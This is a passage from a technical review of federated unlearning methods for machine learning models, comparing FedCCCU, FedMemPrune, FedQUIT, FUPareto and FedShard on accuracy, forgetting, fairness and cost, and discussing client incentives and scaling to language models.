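- *Relabelling*: the client keeps the examples but trains on them with random wrong labels.
- *Zeroing*: the neurons that respond most strongly to the class are set to zero in the shared model.

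Only the client that made the request retrained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for all classes and clients, then for that client's examples of the first class.

| Data | Measured on | Before | Deletion | Relabelling | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | everything | 94.09 | 95.70 | 95.59 | 87.16 |
| Digits | requested class | 98.95 | 97.90 | 96.50 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | everything | 90.88 | 88.46 | 88.62 | 73.66 |
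| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | requested class | 94.33 | 82.77 | 83.67 | 7.94 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | everything | 69.46 | 72.99 | 69.90 | 60.31 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | requested class | 62.86 | 45.71 | 51.43 | 0.00 |

Zeroing did the most damage. Afterward, the digit model got every 0 wrong for all nine clients, although eight of them had not requested any removal. The 7-point drop in overall accuracy is about what losing one of the ten digits would cause. With CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, overall accuracy fell by 17 points. If the nine classes are about equally common, losing one of them accounts for about 9 or 10 points, and the rest comes from lower accuracy on the other eight.

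### Does high accuracy mean that forgetting failed?

The researchers' conclusion that deletion failed on the digits doesn't follow from the fact that the model still recognised more than 96% of the requesting client's zeros. Two other clients still had MNIST zeros, so a model retrained from scratch without the requesting client's zeros would probably recognise them too. Comparing the two models would settle the question, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

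The high score doesn't show that deletion worked either, since the model could score 97.90% whether or not it did. The paper calls its deletion method the gold standard, but in these tests the other eight clients kept models that had already learned from the zeros to be deleted. Averaging those models with the requesting client's new one brings the zeros' influence back, just as hospital C's influence survived in the updates from A and B.

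The effect on the other clients is better evidence. When one client deleted its examples of one class in the nine-class test, the model's accuracy on that class fell by between 6 and 26 points for all nine other clients. The largest drops involve few pictures; a fall from 100% to 77.78%, for example, is consistent with 4 mistakes in 18. But chance alone is unlikely to lower all nine scores.

In other results, accuracy rose after unlearning. The digit model originally recognised only 26% to 29% of the zeros at the three USPS clients. That rose to 52% to 54% after an MNIST client deleted its own zeros, and to about 90% after relabelling. To explain similar gains in the 65-class test, the researchers suggest that unlearning can act as a kind of regularisation, which helps a model generalise. A simpler explanation for the digits is that the original model hadn't finished learning the USPS clients'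 data, so any further training could change its results a lot. Repeated runs would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Sparing the neurons that others need

To reduce the damage from zeroing, the researchers built FedCCCU, which stands for Federated Cross-Client-Constrains Unlearning. It works in three steps:

1. Every client scores the neurons by how much each one contributes to recognising each class in that client's own pictures. It sends the highest scores to the server.
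2. For each neuron on the list for the unwanted class, the server divides the highest score from any other client by the requesting client's score.
3. The server sets the neurons with the lowest ratios to zero.

Suppose two neurons each score 0.8 for the requesting client. The highest score for any other client is 0.2 on the first neuron and 0.8 on the second. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, so the server removes the first neuron and keeps the second.

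In the nine-class test, FedCCCU lowered the requesting client's accuracy on the unwanted class from 94.33% to 16.55%. The client's average accuracy on the other eight classes fell only from 94.0% to 92.7%, whereas ordinary zeroing reduced it to 82.9%.

Ranking neurons by a ratio doesn't protect the other clients' examples of the unwanted class. One client's accuracy on that class fell from 100% to 27.78% and another's from 94.05% to 20.54%, though neither had requested unlearning. The researchers still describe such clients as largely unaffected. The ratio only ranks neurons relative to one another, so if all clients use much the same neurons to recognise aeroplanes, even the lowest-ranked ones matter to every client.

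The 65-class results are hard to interpret because they seem to omit the client that made the request. The scores printed for clients 1 to 3 match those of clients 3 to 5 elsewhere in the paper. FedCCCU requires every client to score its neurons, which is less work than retraining but still extra work for clients that did not request unlearning.

### Removing only what the departing client alone taught

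If other clients have similar pictures, a model that gets all of the departing client's pictures wrong has forgotten too much. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, therefore try to remove only what the model learned from that client and nobody else. For each of the client's pictures, they calculate a memorization score:

score = Pr[original model is right] − Pr[retrained model is right]

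The second probability is an average over several retrained models. If the original model always recognises a picture and the retrained models recognise it 20% of the time, the score is 0.8, and the original model's ability to recognise it comes mostly from the departing client's data. An ordinary picture of a truck may score close to 0, because a model can learn to recognise it from the other clients' pictures of trucks.

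These scores are for testing. The unlearning method, FedMemPrune, doesn't need them, and the departing client can already be gone:

1. The remaining clients send gradients, and the server finds the weights with the smallest average gradient. These weights matter least for the remaining data.
2. The server resets a share of them, often 40%, to fresh random values.
3. The remaining clients train the model for some further rounds.

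The method relies on the idea that a network stores one-off details mainly in weights it rarely uses for anything else. Wei and colleagues don't claim that those weights store only such details.

In tests of FedMemPrune, ten clients trained a model together on CIFAR-10 pictures, divided unevenly among them. After one client left, a model retrained without its pictures still recognised 80.4% of them. The gradient-ascent method of Halimi and colleagues came close to that overall, at 79.2%. But on the 5% of pictures with the highest memorization scores, it recognised 45.0%, compared with 12.2% for retraining. It had forgotten too many ordinary pictures and too few unusual ones, and the two errors nearly cancelled out in the overall score. FedMemPrune recognised 24.0% of the most memorized pictures, the closest to retraining of the seven methods tested.

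The true gap between FedMemPrune and retraining may be smaller than 12 points. The retrained models' scores on the most memorized pictures vary widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. This could happen if one of those models was also used to choose the pictures, since it would get nearly all of them wrong.

Wei and colleagues also removed two, four, six or eight of the ten clients. They measured fairness by the variance of the changes in the remaining clients' losses. This measure is similar to Q from the previous section, and lower is again better.

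| Clients leaving | Accuracy, FedMemPrune | Accuracy, retrained | Variance, FedMemPrune | Variance, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 73.2% | 73.9% | 0.089 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 68.8% | 68.8% | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| 6 | 64.6% | 64.1% | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 51.9% | 50.9% | 0.417 | 0.120 |

FedMemPrune stays within about one point of retraining in every row, so nearly all of the drop from 74% to 52% comes from having less data.

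Fairness holds up until eight clients leave and only two remain. The variance of 0.417 then means that the changes in their losses differ by about 1.3, compared with 0.7 after retraining. One of the two clients evidently fares much worse under the shortcut than the other, though the variance doesn't show which. The method usually takes about half as long as retraining, but it saves little time once most clients have left, because the repair in step 3 is then nearly as much work.

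Whether a special unlearning method is needed also depends on how much the clients' data overlap. When the clients shared almost no classes, continuing to train without the departing client reduced accuracy on its images to 0%, the same as retraining. When their data were very similar, accuracy on those images was still 99.6% after continued training, compared with 77.8% for a retrained model and 78.0% for FedMemPrune.

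This is a problem for the popular backdoor test. The planted pattern conflicts with the other clients' data, so ordinary training soon erases it. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, continued training removed a backdoor quickly but barely lowered accuracy on a client's normal images. A method can therefore pass a backdoor test and still leave most of an honest client's influence in place.

### During the repair and afterwards

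Many federated unlearning methods first damage the model and then let the remaining clients repair it. FedQUIT and FUPareto differ mainly in how much the model's performance drops before it is repaired, which matters to a hospital that uses the model every day.

In *FedQUIT* (Mora, Valerio and colleagues, 2024), the departing client does the unlearning in a single round. For each of its records, the client takes the shared model's scores for the possible answers and replaces the correct answer's score with the lowest one. It then trains the model to match the edited scores.

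Suppose the model scores a patient's X-ray 5 for pneumonia (the correct answer), 3 for bronchitis and 0 for a broken rib, which correspond to probabilities of 88%, 12% and 1%. FedQUIT changes the 5 to 0, so the target probabilities become 5%, 91% and 5%. The model should no longer answer pneumonia, but it should still rate bronchitis as more likely than a broken rib. Mora and colleagues found that preserving the relative scores of the wrong answers limits the damage and makes the repair more accurate.

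*FUPareto* has a gentler target. It lowers the correct answer's score only until it is level with the runner-up, so in the example it stops at 3. The server also tries to protect the remaining clients at every step:

1. It looks for a change to the weights that advances the forgetting and also lowers the remaining clients' losses.
2. If it can't find one, it removes from the forgetting step any component that lies along the remaining clients' gradients, and takes what is left.
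3. It returns to step 1. After 100 rounds of this, a second stage of training improves the model for the remaining clients while pushing its weights away from the old ones.

FedQUIT and FUPareto both report tests on CIFAR-100 with similar networks. FedQUIT reports accuracy on a common test set, while FUPareto reports average accuracy over the remaining clients.

| Test | Before | Right after unlearning | After repair | Retrained |
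|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedQUIT, 1 of 10 leaves, similar data | 59.9% | 25.5% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| FedQUIT, 1 of 10 leaves, uneven data | 53.8% | 45.2% | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| FUPareto, 1 of 20 leaves | 46.0% | 47.5% | 47.7% | 32.8% |
| FUPareto, 5 of 20 leave | 39.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 31.5% |

FedQUIT harms the model more when the clients' data are similar, probably because lowering the model's scores for the correct classes on one client's images affects classes that every client uses. Several competing methods did far worse in that test. Halimi and colleagues' method, for instance, left the model with 1.0% accuracy, no better than guessing among 100 classes.

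Mora and colleagues stopped the repair once accuracy matched that of retraining, so the third column of figures is a poor measure of FedQUIT's quality. The more useful results are how much the model had forgotten and how much computing and data transfer were needed. With uneven data, the repaired model recognised 34.6% of the departed client's pictures, compared with 33.5% for a retrained model and 62.9% for the original. The whole process took about 53 times less computing than retraining with uneven data and 20 times less with similar data. Judging by the amount of data sent, the repair took about 4 rounds with uneven data and 10 with similar data, while retraining took 200.

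The saving is smaller when retraining takes little computing. When ten clients trained a public pretrained network to identify birds, FedQUIT used only 5.4 times less computing than retraining.

FUPareto avoids the temporary drop, but its large lead over retraining is misleading. Losing one client in 20 shouldn't lower accuracy from 46.0% to 32.8%, so the retrained model probably had too little training compared with the original's 2,000 rounds. This makes it impossible to separate the loss caused by missing data from the loss caused by the method. FUPareto's model also becomes more accurate than the original, most likely because the remaining clients keep training it.

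These tests measure forgetting by the success rate of an attack, following earlier work that used planted backdoors. FUPareto lowered that rate from 51.7% to 0.3% when one client left and from 64.1% to 1.8% when five did. These are good results on that measure, but the experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that the measure makes forgetting look easier than it is.

Both papers include FedOSD, an earlier method that also tries to avoid conflicts between forgetting and the remaining clients' training. Right after one client left, FUPareto was 0.6 points more accurate than FedOSD. After five left, it was 2.8 points more accurate, and its attack success rate was 1.8%, compared with 5.6% for FedOSD. With uneven data, FedQUIT was 4 points less accurate than FedOSD right after unlearning, but it needed about a third as much computing overall.

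FUPareto therefore suits a group that has to keep using the model during unlearning, especially if several clients leave together. But the departing clients must take part for 100 rounds, compared with one for FedQUIT.

FUPareto doesn't always affect the remaining clients equally. When five clients left a model that classifies traffic signs, the average accuracy of the other 15 fell from 96.1% to 94.0% at the recommended setting. The standard deviation of their accuracies rose from 1.7 to 5.2 points, so some of the 15 lost much more than two points.

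### Sharing out the work

Unlearning also takes computing time, and most methods leave that work to the remaining clients. *FedShard* reduces the work with a federated version of SISA. It starts with small shards, here groups of clients, and merges them in stages until one shard contains every client.

Suppose there are 27 clients and each merger combines three shards. In the first stage, nine shards of three clients train separately. In the second, three shards of nine clients continue from the merged models, and in the third, all 27 train together. The server saves every shard's model. When a client leaves, only the shards that contained it retrain, one at each stage. If every stage has the same number of rounds, and one unit of work is one client training for one stage, removal takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 units instead of the 3 × 27 = 81 needed to retrain all clients at every stage, so it is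 about twice as fast.

For K clients, P stages and mergers of R shards at a time, the speed-up is

(R − 1)/R · K/(K − 1) · P

The number of stages grows with the logarithm of the number of clients, so FedShard helps large groups much more than small ones. Everyone has to repeat the last stage, but whether a client repeats earlier stages depends on whether it was grouped with the departing client. The departing client's two partners from the first stage have to repeat all three stages, while 18 of the other clients repeat only the last.

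Models trained separately can become too different to combine. In a test with 32 clients on CIFAR-10, accuracy collapsed after simple merging. FedShard instead merges shards whose updates point in different directions, so that each new shard better resembles the whole group, and it trains shards with similar members for longer. With both changes, the final model reached 64.1% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for ordinary federated training.

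The paper also introduces two measures of fairness. For *efficiency fairness*, the researchers calculate the cost Z_c of removing each client c and compare it with the average:

M_e = average of (Z_avg − Z_c)² / |α_c|

α_c is the angle between the client's update and the group's overall update. A small angle means a large contribution, so deviations count for more when the client contributed a lot. The researchers describe this as matching costs to contributions, but M_e is lowest when every removal costs the same, however much each client contributed. It also covers only the total cost of each removal. The unequal burden on partners and strangers in the example above doesn't affect it.

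For *performance fairness*, the measure M_p compares two numbers for each client, both scaled to lie between about 0 and 1. One, x, is how much accuracy on the client's data fell. The other, y, is how different the client's data are from those of the most similar remaining client. The client's score is

(x + y) · (1/x + 1/y)

This is lowest, at 4, when x and y are equal, and rises to 6.25 when x is 0.8 and y is 0.2. A departing client should therefore lose a lot of accuracy if its data are unusual and little if they are common. A client that stays should lose nothing, because its own data are still in the model.

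That last requirement is strict, because even perfect unlearning can be unfair by this measure. In the previous section's example, client 2's loss quadrupled after client 0 left and the group retrained perfectly. M_p also measures differences in data by comparing the angles α, so it treats two clients' data as identical if their angles match, even when the clients pull the model in opposite directions.

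The table shows results for 512 clients with uneven CIFAR-10 data. FedRecovery uses stored updates to cancel a client's influence and adds noise.

| Method | Seconds per removal | M_e | M_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 13,459 | 75.6 | 6.35 |
| FATS | 8,404 | 1,081.7 | 6.67 |
| FedEraser | 4,167 | 41.3 | 9.78 |
| FedRecovery | 17 | 35.9 | 19.06 |
| FedShard | 3,361 | 10.9 | 6.08 |

FATS scores so badly on M_e because it rarely uses each client. Removing a client it never used requires no retraining, while removing one it used early means repeating most of the training. It is debatable whether this is unfair, since a client that can leave without any retraining has little reason to complain, and M_e would give a better score to a system in which every removal required equally heavy computation.

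FedRecovery is by far the fastest method but has the worst M_p. FedShard is four times as fast as retraining here and does well on both fairness measures. With 32 clients, however, it took 562 seconds, compared with 763 for retraining and 223 for FedEraser, so it would save little time for a few hospitals. The largest reported speed-up, 6.2 times, is close to the result for a small table of census records.

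### When one departure leads to another

Clients whose model gets worse may leave too. The FedShard researchers simulated this with 64 clients. They divided the classes into two sets and gave one set to 48 clients and the other to 16, then removed five of the 16. Each remaining client stayed or left according to a simple rule. It left if

ΔY + Z > Y*

where ΔY is the accuracy it lost, Z is its share of the unlearning cost in the same units, and Y* is the accuracy it would give up by leaving.

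Full retraining, FATS and FedShard did not cause any other clients to leave. FedEraser and another approximate method did, and more clients left when the clients' data were more similar. The approximate methods had damaged the model's performance on the departing clients' classes, which 11 remaining clients still needed. After exact removal, those 11 clients' data were enough to keep the classes in the model.

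The rule probably underestimates the risk that clients will leave, because it assumes that a client that leaves has no model at all. A large hospital could train its own. Suppose the shared model had an accuracy of 0.80, the hospital loses 0.10 of that, and its share of the cost is equivalent to another 0.05. Under the rule it stays, because its total loss of 0.15 is less than 0.80. But if it could reach 0.70 alone, it would lose only 0.10 by leaving and would be better off doing so.

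An attacker could cause such damage on purpose by joining with data similar to a rival's and then asking for its removal. In the FedShard tests, 16 of 64 clients did this, harming 21% to 29% of clients under the three approximate methods and none under the exact ones. A group that expects hostile members therefore has a reason to use exact removal, even if it takes more computation.

### Paying clients to stay, or for staying

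The stay-or-leave rule comes from research by Ningning Ding, one of the FedShard researchers, and others. In 2023 they proposed an incentive scheme for federated learning and unlearning that lets a server pay valuable clients to stay. In 2024, Ding, Wei and Berry treated withdrawing data as a strategic decision, in which each client's best choice depends on what the others do.

The hospital in the last example loses 0.15 by staying and 0.10 by leaving, so any payment worth more than 0.05 would keep it in the group. The others should be willing to pay if they would lose more than that when it left.

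Payments can also compensate clients after another client leaves. When client 0 leaves in the three-client example, client 2's loss rises from 2 to 8 and client 10's falls from 18 to 8. If both value a unit of loss equally, client 10 gains 10 and client 2 loses 6. Any payment between 6 and 10 from client 10 to client 2 leaves both better off than before client 0 left. A smaller payment may be enough to keep client 2 in the group. Client 2 could reach a loss of 5 alone, so it needs only slightly more than 3 to prefer staying.

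In this simple model, perfect forgetting never raises the remaining clients' average loss, so the winners always gain enough to compensate the losers. The argument leaves out the burden of retraining and of having less data, and it doesn't cover approximate methods, which can make everybody worse off.

Running such a scheme would be difficult. Only the clients can measure their own losses, so client 2 has a reason to exaggerate. Paying clients to stay also rewards those who threaten to leave. A hospital paid to keep its contribution in the model would still have to deal with valid erasure requests from its patients, because it can't sell their right to erasure.

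### Small classifiers and large language models

The networks in these tests are small. The ResNet-18 used to test FedQUIT has about 11 million weights, and the FedShard test of merging used a network with two convolutional layers. The number of clients ranges from nine in the digit test to 512 for FedShard. That range fits a group of hospitals or banks, but not the millions of phones that might train a keyboard model together.

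None of the five papers tests a large language model. Mora and colleagues come closest, with a small network trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, which were divided among 80 clients. FedQUIT lowered the network's accuracy from 57.9% to 53.2%, and further training brought it back to 57.9%. The repaired model predicted the departed client's text with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for a retrained model. FedQUIT and the further training together took about one-twelfth of the computing that retraining required.

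FedQUIT's clients exchanged 3 gigabytes to remove one of ten clients with uneven data. The same number of rounds would require nearly a terabyte for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, which takes up about 310 times as much space as the ResNet-18. Clients could avoid most of that traffic by freezing a public language model and training only a small LoRA add-on together. Unlearning would then change the add-on, but any information the public model already contained about the departed client's subject would remain.

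FedQUIT's target may also suit language less well than images. The correct next word in a hospital's notes is often "the" or "patient", and training the model to rank it last would damage wording that every other client needs. Yoon and colleagues found that a little harmless training can repair such wording and also restore the forgotten facts. In a federation, the remaining clients do that training as soon as they start repairing the model.
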